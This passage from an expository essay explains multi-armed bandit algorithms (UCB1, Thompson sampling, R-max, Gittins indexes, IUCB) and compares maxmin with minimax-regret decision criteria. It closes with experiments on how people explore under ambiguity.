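Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, had already proved that regret must grow at least logarithmically. If $N_j(T)$ is the number of times the learner plays a worse arm $j$ in $T$ rounds, then

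$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{E[N_j(T)]}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{D(p_j\,\|\,p^*)},$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy between the payoff distributions of arm $j$ and the best arm. The bound applies to any rule whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$, whatever the arms' true means. This condition excludes a rule such as "always play the first arm", which has no regret if the first arm happens to be the best but loses a fixed amount per round if it isn't.

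The bound holds because an arm that looks worse might really be slightly better than all the others and have given low rewards by chance. After $m$ trials, the chance of such low rewards is roughly $e^{-mD}$. If the learner stopped trying the arm after $m=\tfrac12\ln T/D$ trials, this chance would be about $T^{-1/2}$. With that probability, it would miss the best arm for nearly $T$ rounds, so its expected loss would grow like $T^{1/2}$, faster than the condition allows.

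For arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.8, $D$ is about 0.223, so each tenfold increase in the number of rounds requires about 10 more trials of the worse arm. The guarantee for UCB1 is an upper bound of about 205 more trials. UCB2, a more complicated version by Auer and colleagues, lowers that bound to close to 13.

Regret grows logarithmically because the learner doesn't know how good the best arm is. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) study a learner with two arms that knows the higher mean and the gap $\Delta$ between the means, but not which arm is which. Its regret never exceeds $\Delta+16/\Delta$, or about 54 when the gap is 0.3, however long it plays.

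### How much optimism is enough

A learner with a fixed amount of optimism can still get stuck with the worse option. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) study a sequence of customers who each choose one of two products after reading all earlier reviews. A customer may estimate a product's value anywhere within $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ of its average review, where $n$ is the number of reviews, and then buys the product with the higher estimate. UCB1 corresponds to always using the top of this range, with $\eta$ growing over time as $2\ln t$.

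If $\eta$ stays fixed and both products start with enough reviews, there is a positive probability that no customer ever buys the better product, however many arrive. This probability falls exponentially as $\eta$ increases. An unlucky set of early reviews can push the better product's upper bound below the other product's true quality, and the bound stays there as long as no one buys the product and reviews it. In UCB1, the growing $\ln t$ term raises the bound until someone tries the product again.

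Pessimism of any strength carries this risk. If both products start with $N_0$ reviews and are close in quality, Banihashem and colleagues show that the probability of permanent failure is at least of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. They derive the same bound for customers who judge each product by its average review. Severe pessimism matters more when one option has a much longer record than the other, as in the example with 100 trials of one option and 4 of the other.

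If even a small fraction $q$ of customers are sufficiently optimistic, they generate enough reviews of the better product for everyone else, including pessimists, to buy it too. The loss from waiting for those reviews grows only in proportion to $1/q$. Pessimism therefore prevents its own correction only when pessimists have to rely on data from their own choices.

A learner can sometimes succeed without optimism. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) study a greedy learner, which always plays the best arm under the model that best fits its data. They show that its success depends on whether its set of models contains a "decoy", a false model that ranks an inferior arm as best but correctly predicts that arm's average payoff. If there is a decoy, a greedy learner that starts with one observation of each arm may get stuck on the inferior arm forever. Otherwise,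 its regret grows at most logarithmically.

In the running example, if the unknown arm is good, the model in which it is bad is a decoy, because the safe arm is best under that model and pays the 0.5 that the model predicts. If the unknown arm is bad, there is no decoy, because playing the arm reveals that it is bad. There is also no decoy if the learner has only the original arm and its mirror image, because playing either arm reveals both.

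### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a way to explore without an explicit bonus. In Thompson sampling, the learner starts with a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. Each round, it draws one possible mean for each arm at random from its current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. As Banihashem and colleagues explain, it therefore plays each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best, a pattern that psychologists call probability matching.

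If the learner in the earlier example initially considered every success rate equally likely, it now expects the new arm to succeed one time in three. It gives the new arm about a 19% chance of being better than the familiar one, and therefore tries it in about 19% of rounds, whereas UCB1 would choose it for certain. That percentage rises if the trials go well.

Thompson sampling also avoids the certainty trap in the running example. The neutral learner with a discount factor of 0.9 gave up on the unknown arm when its belief that the arm was good fell to 0.06. A Thompson sampler with the same belief still tries the arm in 6% of rounds, so if the arm is good, the sampler eventually learns this. Giving up is still optimal by the neutral learner's own standard, because it discounts the later gains that would justify more trials.

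Thompson sampling has regret of the same order as UCB1, but it depends on rare, extreme draws. Banihashem and colleagues consider a version that moves any draw outside a confidence interval of fixed $\eta$ to that interval's edge. This version can fail permanently, as moderate optimism can.

Even purely random exploration can work. Auer and colleagues study a learner that usually plays the arm with the best average but sometimes picks an arm at random. If the probability of a random pick is fixed, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If that probability falls at a suitable rate proportional to $1/t$, where $t$ is the round number, regret grows only logarithmically. In simulations of seven bandit problems, the version with the falling probability almost always did best when tuned to each problem, but no single setting worked well on all seven. A variant of UCB1 that adjusts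 the bonus to the variance of the payoffs did about as well in most cases without such tuning.

### Environments with states

In many problems, an action changes the learner's situation, or state, as well as its payoff. The learner may then have to take many unrewarding actions in a row before reaching something worth knowing. R-max, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in the early 2000s, extends optimism to such problems. It treats each combination of state and action as unknown until the learner has tried it a set number of times, and assumes every unknown combination leads to the highest possible payoff forever.

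The learner then plans as if this model were true. If its plan avoids the unknown combinations, it is already doing nearly as well as it can. Otherwise, the plan takes it to one of them, and it gets new data.

For example, suppose there are ten rooms in a row. The first pays 0.2 per period, the next eight pay nothing, and the learner has never visited the tenth. Payoffs cannot exceed 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying in the first room is worth 2.0. An R-max learner assumes that the tenth room pays 1 per period, so it values the nine-move trip there at $0.9^9/0.1\approx3.9$ and sets off. A pessimistic learner that assumes the tenth room pays nothing never leaves the first. A learner that sometimes moves at random would rarely reach the tenth room, because it would keep turning back.

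UCRL, which Peter Auer and Ronald Ortner developed a few years later, resembles UCB1 more closely. It keeps a confidence interval for every average payoff and every probability of moving from one state to another. It picks the environment with the highest achievable payoff among all those that fit the intervals. It follows the best plan for that environment until it has enough new data, then recalculates.

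The regret guarantee for a later version, UCRL2, requires that the learner can get from any state to any other, which excludes environments with irreversible harm. An optimistic learner can correct its errors only if it can recover from them. The result on decoys extends to a standard class of problems with states, those in which the learner returns to the start after each episode, so greedy learners can get permanently stuck there too.

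### The Gittins index as an upper confidence bound

A patient Bayesian with neutral preferences can look just as optimistic as UCB1. In the running example with a discount factor of 0.9, this learner plays the unknown arm as long as the arm's chance of being good is above about 0.16. At that threshold, it expects only 0.30 from the next play but values the arm as much as a sure 0.5.

Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, gives an exact version of this for arms with normally distributed payoffs. Suppose the learner's belief about an arm's mean is itself normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. As the discount factor $\delta$ approaches 1, the Gittins index approaches

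$$\mu+\Phi^{-1}(\delta)\,\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\delta)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability $\delta$. It is about 2.33 for $\delta=0.99$ and 3.09 for $\delta=0.999$. In this approximation, a learner with $\delta=0.99$ ranks the arm by a value that it believes the arm has only a 1% chance of exceeding.

This is because a patient learner loses little by testing an arm. The index is the highest charge per play that the learner would pay if it could stop at any time. The learner can pay the charge for a while, then stop unless the arm turns out to be worth more. If the arm is worth more, the learner benefits for a very long time, which makes up for many failed tests. The fair charge must therefore be so high that the arm is rarely worth more.

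The learner still expects $\mu$ from the next play, so its beliefs are not optimistic. A Bayesian can therefore use upper confidence bounds, as can someone without a prior. Lai shows in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that a class of rules based on these bounds is asymptotically optimal by both Bayesian and frequentist standards.

The equivalence holds only in the limit. Russo warns that the Gittins index accounts for payoff noise and the length of the horizon, whereas upper confidence bounds do not and may explore wastefully. A simulation by Cohen and Treetanthiploet shows that the effect can be large. They gave several algorithms 50 arms, ten initial trials of each and 10,000 further plays. UCB was still exploring heavily at the end, with high regret and very few plays of the best arm. If the 10,000 plays were split evenly, each arm would get 200, and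 its bonus would still be about 0.3, too large to separate arms with similar means.

Cohen and Treetanthiploet also tested their robust Gittins index, which rises with patience and falls with ambiguity aversion. Moderate ambiguity aversion reduced both typical regret and its variation across simulations. Too much made the learner settle early, often on an inferior arm. With many arms and limited time, some ambiguity aversion can therefore help by reducing exploration that the learner would not have time to benefit from.

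### Optimistic action and a taste for ambiguity

An optimistic rule differs from an ambiguity-seeking preference. An ambiguity-seeking learner likes unknown probabilities and might rank actions by their highest expected utility over a set of priors. Like UCB1, it may choose the new arm after 104 plays, but not because of what it will learn.

The difference appears in the last round, when information has no further use. A patient Bayesian then takes the familiar arm, because she expects 0.5 from it and only 0.33 from the new one. The ambiguity seeker still takes the new arm. UCB1 does too, but only because its formula doesn't account for when the rounds end. A designer who knew it was the last round would have no reason to keep the bonus.

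It also appears when the learner can buy information separately. In a single period of the running example, suppose the ambiguity seeker thinks the unknown arm could have any probability of being good. The seeker values the arm at 0.8, as if it were certainly good, and so would pay nothing to find out whether the arm is good. A neutral learner with $p=0.5$ would pay up to 0.15.

Exploration alone doesn't reveal a learner's attitude to ambiguity. Banihashem and colleagues suggest that a customer's optimism or pessimism may reflect their attitude to risk. This makes sense for someone who buys only once, because only later customers benefit from their review. A learner who will choose again may try the same unfamiliar option because they are patient, even if they don't like uncertainty. Someone may even choose UCB1 out of caution, because its regret guarantee holds for any payoff distributions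 between 0 and 1.

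## Guarding against low payoff or against regret

A learner that uses maxmin expected utility avoids unfamiliar arms because it guards against a low payoff. UCB1 is also designed for the worst case, but it guards against regret, so it favors unfamiliar arms.

In the running example, a maxmin learner that considers every prior possible never tries the unknown arm, however long the horizon, because under one of those priors the arm is certain to be bad.

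### The regret solution of the example

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the plan $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_\pi\max_\theta\left\{\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta)\right\},$$

where $V(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected total payoff of plan $\pi$ if model $\theta$ is true. The first term inside the braces is what a learner who knew $\theta$ would earn. Over ten periods, the plans compare as follows.

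| Plan | Payoff if good / bad | Regret if good / bad | Worst regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never try the unknown arm | 5.00 / 5.00 | 3.00 / 0 | 3.00 |
| Always choose it | 8.00 / 2.00 | 0 / 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Try once, stay only after a success | 7.46 / 4.16 | 0.54 / 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Leave once failures lead by one | 7.37 / 4.51 | 0.63 / 0.49 | 0.63 |
| The same, but sometimes forgive a first failure | 7.45 / 4.45 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.55 |

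Under the third plan, the first play of a bad arm adds 0.3 to the learner's regret. That play succeeds by luck one time in five, and the learner then plays the arm nine more times, so the expected regret is 0.3 + 0.2 · 9 · 0.3 = 0.84. The first play of a good arm fails one time in five, and the learner then forgoes 0.3 in each of the nine remaining periods, so the expected regret is 0.54. The learner who guards against regret therefore experiments, while the learner who guards against low payoff takes the first plan.

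The last plan is the minimax-regret solution. If the first play fails, the learner tries the arm again with probability about 0.2. A Bayesian with $p\approx0.46$ would be indifferent between leaving and trying again at that point, and would expect a regret of 0.55 either way. No plan has a lower average regret under that prior, so no plan can have a lower regret in both cases.

The contrast grows with the horizon. Over 1,000 periods, a learner who never tries the arm risks a regret of 300, while one who tries it and stops once failures outnumber successes by four risks only about 2.

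### Savage's objection

Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Savage criticized the maxmin rule as "ultrapessimistic" because a person who follows it may act as if completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they have.

The problem arises even when the data are free. Suppose the learner must choose once between the arms after seeing 100 plays of the unknown arm, all successes. A rule that chooses the unknown arm after such a record will very occasionally choose a bad one, since a bad arm can succeed 100 times in a row. If the arm is bad, the rule's expected payoff is therefore slightly below 0.5. Ignoring the record and taking the safe arm guarantees 0.5, so the maxmin learner plans to do that.

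*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves a general version of this result, showing that maxmin typically leads to "no-data rules", which keep the status quo whatever the evidence shows.

The criterion also affects what the learner would pay for information. In a single period, a maxmin learner with no restriction on its prior would pay nothing to learn the unknown arm's type, because if the arm is bad, it earns 0.5 with or without the information. Without the information, a regret minimizer chooses between the arms by tossing a fair coin, which gives a regret of 0.15 whether the unknown arm is good or bad. It would therefore pay up to 0.15 for the information, as much as a neutral learner with $p=0.5$.

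Ignoring data can be sensible when the learner has no idea how the data relate to the payoff. *When Ignorance is Bliss* considers a decision maker who knows how likely each outcome is but allows for every possible relationship between the outcome and a signal. If the payoffs do not depend on the signal, ignoring it gives the best worst-case result. The machine with the coloured light was an example. Savage's objection has force when the learner knows how the data bear on the choice, as is the case after 100 successes.

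Minimax regret can neglect relevant evidence too. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) gives an example in which Savage's complaint applies to minimax regret but not to the maxmin rule. The same can happen in a medical case where an illness has one of three causes. Drug 1 is worth 1 against the first cause, drug 2 is worth 1 against the second, and drug 3 is worth 0.4 against the third. Each drug is worthless against the other causes. A test can show whether the third cause is present.

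Without the test, a doctor who minimizes worst-case regret tosses a coin to choose between drugs 1 and 2. The regret is then 0.5 under either of the first two causes and 0.4 under the third. The test would eliminate the regret under the third cause but leave the worst-case regret at 0.5, so this doctor would pay nothing for it. A maxmin doctor would pay up to about 0.18, because the test raises the worst-case payoff from 0.22 to 0.40.

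Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replies that minimax regret withstands this criticism better than it first appears to, partly because a test that fully revealed the cause would reduce regret to zero. A regret minimizer would therefore always benefit from a good enough experiment, unless one action is best in every case. In the running example, by contrast, no experiment, however good, has positive value to the maxmin learner.

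### Choosing treatments from trial data

Economists developed minimax regret mainly for choosing treatments after a trial. Manski's *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004) applied it to data from randomized experiments. Stoye's *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (2009) calculated exact regret for a choice between two treatments, without large-sample approximations.

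The regret of a rule is the probability that it picks the wrong treatment multiplied by the loss from doing so. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that regret, unlike a conventional hypothesis test, treats the two possible mistakes symmetrically.

Suppose an old drug works for half of patients and a new one for either 80% or 20%, and three patients have tried the new drug. If the doctor adopts it after at least two successes, the chance of a mistake is 0.104 in either case, and the regret per future patient is 0.031. No rule has a lower worst-case regret. A test that allows at most a 5% chance of adopting an inferior drug would require three successes. It would reject a good drug 49% of the time, which raises the regret from a good drug to 0.146 and lowers the regret from a bad one to 0.002.

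In this work, someone else has already run the trial. It answers Savage's question of whether a cautious person should use evidence, but not whether they should also give up some payoff to produce it, as a bandit learner has to.

### The worst case for a bandit algorithm

UCB1's regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds when the gap between the arms is fixed, but its worst-case regret over all possible gaps grows faster. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, cites a theorem that for any learner, there is a set of $K$ arms with payoffs of −1 or 1 on which its regret over $T$ rounds is at least $\sqrt{KT}/10$. The hard cases have gaps of about $\sqrt{K/T}$, which are too small to detect reliably in $T$ rounds, but the losses still add up. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is about 32.

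A variant of UCB achieves this rate up to a constant, so the minimax regret of the bandit problem is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. The average regret per round therefore goes to zero as $T$ grows. A learner that might never try one of the arms cannot achieve this rate, since that arm could be the best by a wide margin.

In adversarial bandit problems, arms need not have stable payoff distributions. An opponent sets the payoffs in every round and may use everything the learner has done so far. The learner is compared with the best single arm in hindsight. A learner that does not randomize does badly, because the opponent can predict its choice. With two arms, the opponent can give 0 to the arm the learner is about to play and 1 to the other. The learner then gets 0 in every round, while one of the arms has yielded 1 in at least half of the rounds.

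Randomizing prevents this, because the opponent must set the payoffs before it knows which arm the learner will draw. Exp3, a standard algorithm for this problem, plays each arm with a probability that rises with the arm's estimated past payoffs. It receives only the payoff of the arm it plays, so it divides that payoff by the probability of playing that arm. For example, a payoff of 1 from an arm it plays one time in ten counts as 10. This weighting makes the estimates correct on average. Exp3's regret is also of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Facing an opponent therefore barely changes how fast regret grows, and the learner still has to try every arm.

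### Imprecise probabilities with a regret guarantee

Kosoy combines the maxmin criterion with regret. In an imprecise bandit, each arm has a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Whenever the learner plays an arm, nature may choose any distribution in that arm's set and may change its choice from round to round. The learner doesn't know the sets, but its class of hypotheses about them includes the true one.

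In one of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's doses every month. The probability of one symptom depends on the doses in a way the doctor can learn. A second symptom is unpredictable and may depend on the patient's history, so the doctor can only guard against it.

If $h(x)$ is the true credal set of arm $x$, regret is

$$R_T=T\,\max_x\min_{P\in h(x)}E_P[r]-E\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\right].$$

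The benchmark is the payoff that a learner who knew the credal sets could guarantee, which is less demanding than the payoff of the best arm in hindsight. Suppose arm Y has an average payoff of 0.5, while the average payoff of arm X can vary between 0.4 and 0.9. The benchmark is then 0.5, which the learner can guarantee by playing Y. If X averages 0.8 throughout, a learner who always plays Y has no regret by this measure, although it earns 0.3 less per round than it would by playing X.

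Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that the guarantee is stronger than it looks because several hypotheses may be true at once. If the learner's class also includes the hypothesis that X always averages 0.8, the learner must have low regret against that hypothesis too, so it must earn nearly 0.8. Appel and Kosoy prefer the weaker benchmark because regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length in some problems with states.

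Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, explores by optimism:

1. It keeps a set of hypotheses that are consistent with the data.
2. It picks the hypothesis under which the guaranteed payoff is highest.
3. It plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome can narrow the set substantially.
4. It removes the hypotheses that fit poorly and starts again.

The learner is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do within it. The maxmin learner in the running example never experiments because it is also pessimistic about the arm's type, which it could have learned. IUCB's regret grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when the hypotheses have a suitable linear structure.

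Appel and Kosoy extend the approach to problems with states. Their algorithm randomizes among actions so that its regret is low under every hypothesis that the data from those actions couldn't rule out. It can accept high regret under other hypotheses because the same actions would soon show whether they are true. They suggest uses such as a robot that works among people, whose behaviour no single probability distribution describes well. But they do not show that the algorithm runs in a reasonable time.

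*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for one linear case. In a first version, the learner plays an arm for a block of $n$ rounds. If the average outcome fits its current estimate, the learner loses at most about $1/\sqrt n$ per round. If not, it enlarges the estimate, which can happen only about $\log n$ times. The total regret is then roughly $n\log n+T/\sqrt n$, or about $T^{2/3}$ for the best $n$. The final version ends a block as soon as the outcomes clearly don't fit, which reduces regret to about $\sqrt T$. Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so those versions probably have no fast algorithm.

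### An unwanted option that changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding an option the learner doesn't take can change the choice among the others. This violates what decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Suppose the learner in the ten-period example can also sign a contract that occupies all ten periods. The contract earns 8 if the unknown arm is bad and loses 20 if it is good. Its regret is 28 if the arm is good, so the learner won't sign it. But the option to sign raises the best possible payoff with a bad arm from 5 to 8, which adds 3 to the regret of every other plan if the arm is bad.

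The safe arm now has a regret of 3.0 whether the unknown arm is good or bad. Any plan that tries the unknown arm has a regret above 3.0 if the arm is bad. Mixing in a small chance of signing the contract doesn't help, because it adds too much regret if the arm is good. The contract therefore makes the learner stop experimenting, even though the learner would never sign it. The contract has no such effect on a maxmin learner or on a Bayesian who rejects it.

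Minimax regret does satisfy weaker forms of independence. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes one of Stoye's axioms, which applies when an existing option does at least as well as a new one in every scenario. Adding the new option then can't change the decision unless the learner chooses it. An option that is worse than another in every case therefore doesn't change the decision, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) also notes. The contract can change the decision because it is the best choice if the arm is bad.

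Manski replies that independence is not a virtue in itself, and that violating it does not lead minimax regret to choose a dominated rule, one that another rule beats in some cases and matches in the rest. This defends the criterion against the charge of wasting payoff, but its choice still depends on which options the analyst includes. This dependence is less of a difficulty in a standard bandit problem, where the arms determine the list of options.

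A second difficulty is that the learner may change its plan. The worst-case regret of 0.55 is for a plan fixed at the start. If the learner instead recalculates after every play, again ruling out no prior, past failures don't affect its calculation, and it keeps trying the arm until the last few periods. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret that avoids such changes of plan.

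### Which criterion is robust?

Sniedovich (2008) observes in *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model* that the search for robustness is almost synonymous with maxmin or variants such as minimax regret. Because "robust" can refer to either criterion, the word doesn't indicate whether a learner will experiment.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) stresses that the two criteria lead to the same choice only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best achievable payoff is the same under every model, because regret is then a constant minus the payoff. If the original arm and its mirror image are the only options, the better one pays 0.8 on average whichever it is. A maxmin learner that plans in advance then uses its data just as a regret minimizer does. Savage's objection depends on having something like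 the safe arm, which lets a learner secure the worst-case payoff by ignoring the data.

When the two criteria lead to different choices, the better one depends on which loss the learner most needs to avoid. In the ten-period example, the regret minimizer gives up 0.55 of a guaranteed 5.00 to gain 2.45 if the arm is good. This seems a good trade for a firm that tests many products, but not for someone who needs the full 5.00 to survive.

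Regret also has to count payoffs that the learner never finds out it missed. Manski measures regret by how far a choice falls short of the best one, whether or not anyone discovers the shortfall. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* studies a decision maker who may not learn the true state after acting, and finds that they prefer less information to more. Such a learner could favor the safe arm because choosing it never reveals what the unknown arm would have yielded.

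## What experiments with people show

People who choose between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one sometimes experiment too little and sometimes too much. Meyer and Shi (1995), in *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity*, asked subjects to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical airlines. The subjects knew how often one airline left on time but could learn about the other only by flying with it. Their task was to get as many on-time departures as they could over a fixed number of trips. They tried the unknown airline less than an optimal learner would when it looked promising, and more when it looked unpromising. They also switched airlines more often when on-time departures were rarer.

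Ambiguity aversion explains only half of this. It makes the unknown airline less attractive whatever its record, so it should also reduce the number of trips people take on that airline when it looks unpromising. Random mistakes would explain both errors. Someone who picks an airline by coin toss one time in five will fly with the unknown airline 90% of the time when they always should, and 10% of the time when they never should. People who adjust their beliefs too little in response to evidence would make similar errors, because good and bad records would both seem less extreme than they are.

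In some other bandit tasks, people choose the arm with the lower expected payoff more often than an optimal player would. They do this partly because they repeat their last choice and overreact to its latest result, and they often avoid the arm they know less about. The number of lower-payoff choices is therefore a poor measure of how much people value information.

### Low indexes and high bids

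Anderson's experiments measure willingness to experiment separately from willingness to pay for information. In the 2012 article, Anderson used six two-armed bandits and, for each, elicited a subject's Gittins index for an arm and the most the subject would pay to learn an arm's true mean. The indexes were significantly below optimal, while the amounts subjects would pay were significantly above optimal. According to the University of Rhode Island's *Experimental Economics Application*, each arm either pays or doesn't, its chance of paying comes from a beta distribution, and subjects buy information in a separate task.

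The two-period version of the running example shows why both numbers are useful. The first number in the table is the highest safe payoff per period that a person would give up to try the unknown arm. If the safe arm pays 0.3, the second is the most they would pay before the first period to find out whether the unknown arm is good. Everyone except the pessimist thinks the unknown arm is equally likely to be good or bad.

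| Person | Safe payoff forgone | Price of information |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximizes expected payoff | 0.560 | 0.100 |
| Gives the second period half weight | 0.536 | 0.075 |
| Overlooks what the first play can teach | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Updates too little (odds change by a factor of 2, not 4) | 0.533 | 0.100 |
| Pessimist with $p=0.4$ | 0.500 | 0.112 |
| Risk-averse, with utility $-e^{-x}$ for total winnings $x$ | 0.417 | 0.181 |
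| Ambiguity-averse, smooth model with $\lambda=1$ | 0.494 | 0.115 |

Impatience lowers both the index and the price of information. Overlooking what the first play teaches, or updating too little, lowers only the index. Anderson's subjects paid too much for information, which none of these three mistakes would cause.

Pessimism and risk aversion are harder to rule out because, in this example, each lowers the index and raises the price of information, just as ambiguity aversion does. The pessimist maximizes expected utility with a single prior, but is almost indistinguishable from the ambiguity-averse person. A low index and a high price together therefore rule out expected utility only if subjects accept the stated chances and have little aversion to ordinary risk.

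Two earlier experiments in Anderson's thesis help assess some of these alternative explanations. In the first, subjects chose among uncertain options with no cost of experimenting, and the risk around each option's mean was constant. They seemed to understand that information had value, but they still experimented less than was optimal. In the second, subjects reported their Gittins indexes so that Anderson could test for hyperbolic discounting, a disproportionate preference for immediate rewards. The degree of present bias changed over time, although the model assumes it is constant. Anderson concludes that neither hyperbolic discounting nor risk aversion fits the results of the third experiment, on ambiguity. Quantal response, in which people make random errors but are less likely to make those that reduce their payoff more, does not fit them either.

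One result counts against ambiguity aversion too. The subjects' errors changed with the length of the bandit problem but not with small changes in the mean and variance of the distribution that determined the arms' quality. If ambiguity aversion caused the errors, those small changes should have affected them. Anderson suggests mental shortcuts as another likely cause, since planning many periods ahead is difficult. A shortcut could lower the index in long problems even if subjects were not ambiguity-averse.

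If subjects know the distribution from which the arms' qualities are drawn, they face compound risk, a lottery over lotteries with known probabilities, rather than ambiguity in the strict sense. Anderson counts a dislike of compound risk as ambiguity aversion. The economist Yoram Halevy found in 2007 that people who dislike compound risk also tend to dislike ambiguity, so Anderson's results may carry over to ambiguity, but the experiment did not test this directly.

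### Failing to notice a chance to learn

Stefan Trautmann and Richard Zeckhauser studied a simpler mistake in experiments published in 2013. People bet on the colours of poker chips drawn from bags, and they often avoided bags whose mix of colours they didn't know, even when a first draw could have helped them with a later bet.

A hypothetical pair of bets shows why ambiguity aversion need not explain such a choice. One bag holds equal numbers of red and blue chips, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. A person bets twice on the same bag, can choose the colour each time, and sees the first chip before it goes back in the bag. With the known bag, they expect to win one of the two bets.

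With the unknown bag, they can toss a coin to choose the first colour, then bet on whichever colour comes up. If a share $q$ of the chips is red, the first bet wins with probability ½ and the second wins with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2\ge\tfrac12.$$

If 70% of the chips have the same colour, the second bet wins 58% of the time. So the plan does at least as well as the known bag whatever the mix of colours, and better unless the split is even. Someone who plans ahead and treats the coin toss as a known chance can dislike ambiguity and still have no reason to prefer the known bag. If people strictly prefer it, that is better evidence that they haven't noticed what they could learn from the first draw than that they dislike ambiguity.

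This kind of design separates the two explanations because the person can choose the colour. But in the running example, trying a bad arm always costs money, and no choice of colour can hedge that cost.

### Paying to practise

Engle-Warnick and Laszlo (2016), in *Learning-by-Doing in an Ambiguous Environment*, tested whether a person's attitude to ambiguity predicts behaviour in a separate task. They first measured the attitudes of 106 people in Montreal with five choices. In each, a subject could accept a lottery with unknown probabilities or pay 50 cents for one with the same prizes and even odds. The ambiguous lotteries used a bag of ten blue and yellow chips. Subjects chose the winning colour, so pessimism about one colour could not explain why someone paid to avoid the ambiguous lottery. Separate choices between safer and riskier lotteries measured risk aversion. Subjects earned an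 average of 20 Canadian dollars, plus 10 dollars for attending.

About a month later, 72 of them returned for a game that lasted 25 rounds. They began with an inefficient technology and had to decide when to switch permanently to a better one. The computer did all the Bayesian updating about both technologies. Switching in round 8 was best and earned about 20 dollars on average, while never switching earned about 9. Switching immediately was the worst choice because the computer had not yet learned how to use the better technology. The subjects did not know the equations behind the game but could practise it for 50 cents a time before playing for money.

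Subjects who had paid more often to avoid ambiguity also paid more often to practise. The correlation was only 0.21, but the effect was statistically significant in a regression that accounted for risk aversion. Each additional choice to avoid ambiguity lowered the probability of practising exactly once by 5.6 percentage points and raised the probability of practising twice by 4.1 points.

In the regression, risk aversion predicts practice at the same level of significance as ambiguity aversion but in the opposite direction, with more risk-averse subjects practising less. This result does not support the claim in the abstract and conclusion that ambiguity preferences predict behaviour in the game but risk preferences do not. The two attitudes do appear to have separate effects.

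The computer did the updating, so mistakes with Bayes' rule are unlikely to explain the differences. The price is a bigger concern. Subjects could pay 50 cents to avoid ambiguity in the first session and 50 cents to practise in the second, and those who care little about small sums would do both more often, whatever they think of ambiguity.

The results fit the theory for information that learners can buy at a known price. They are much weaker evidence about bandits because a practice round, unlike a bandit trial, carries no risk of a bad payoff. More practice did not lead to higher earnings, and the few subjects who practised four times earned less than those who never practised. Ambiguity aversion had no significant effect on earnings in the game.

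### Watching a signal before a bet

*Learning under Ambiguity when Information Acquisition is Costly* (Georgalos and Hey, 2019) tested Epstein and Ji's stopping model with 114 subjects at the University of York. One bag held 50 red and 50 blue tokens. The other held more of one colour (65 or 80 tokens, depending on the group), but subjects didn't know which colour. In each of 20 rounds, they could watch a noisy signal of the bias for up to a minute, at a cost of 2 or 4 pence per second. They then chose a bag and a colour. One round, chosen at random, counted for payment, with a prize of £10 minus the cost of watching. Everyone also received £5 for attending.

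In the model, only people with strong ambiguity aversion decline to watch the signal, and they bet on the known bag. Subjects watched in 64% of rounds. Eleven never did, and 45 watched in every round. When subjects didn't watch, they chose the known bag 74% of the time. Georgalos and Hey classify 14 subjects, or 12%, as extremely ambiguity-averse because they watched in fewer than five rounds and usually chose the known bag when they didn't watch.

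This classification depends on a weak test. The computer chose the direction of the bias at random before each round. A subject who considered both directions equally likely and didn't watch would have the same chance of winning with either bag. They might choose the known bag out of habit, and decline to watch because they thought the signal was too noisy or wanted to finish. To identify ambiguity aversion, the experiment would also have to show that subjects would give up money for the known bag.

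Other results conflict with the model. It predicts that nobody who starts watching will end up betting on the known bag, but subjects did so in 14% of the rounds in which they watched. The share was about 20% when the bias was small and 9% when it was large, which suggests that some people watched, found the signal inconclusive and gave up. Doubling the price reduced the average watching time from 17.8 to 14.5 seconds with the larger bias, as the model predicts, but increased it from 9.7 to 14.9 seconds with the smaller bias.

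Georgalos and Hey compare two models statistically and assign 47% of subjects to ordinary Bayesian learning and 53% to Epstein and Ji's model. They include only people who watched and then bet on the ambiguous bag at least once, so the comparison leaves out everyone who never watched, including any whom strong ambiguity aversion kept from learning. It also cannot show whether a third model would fit better.

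### Waiting to invest

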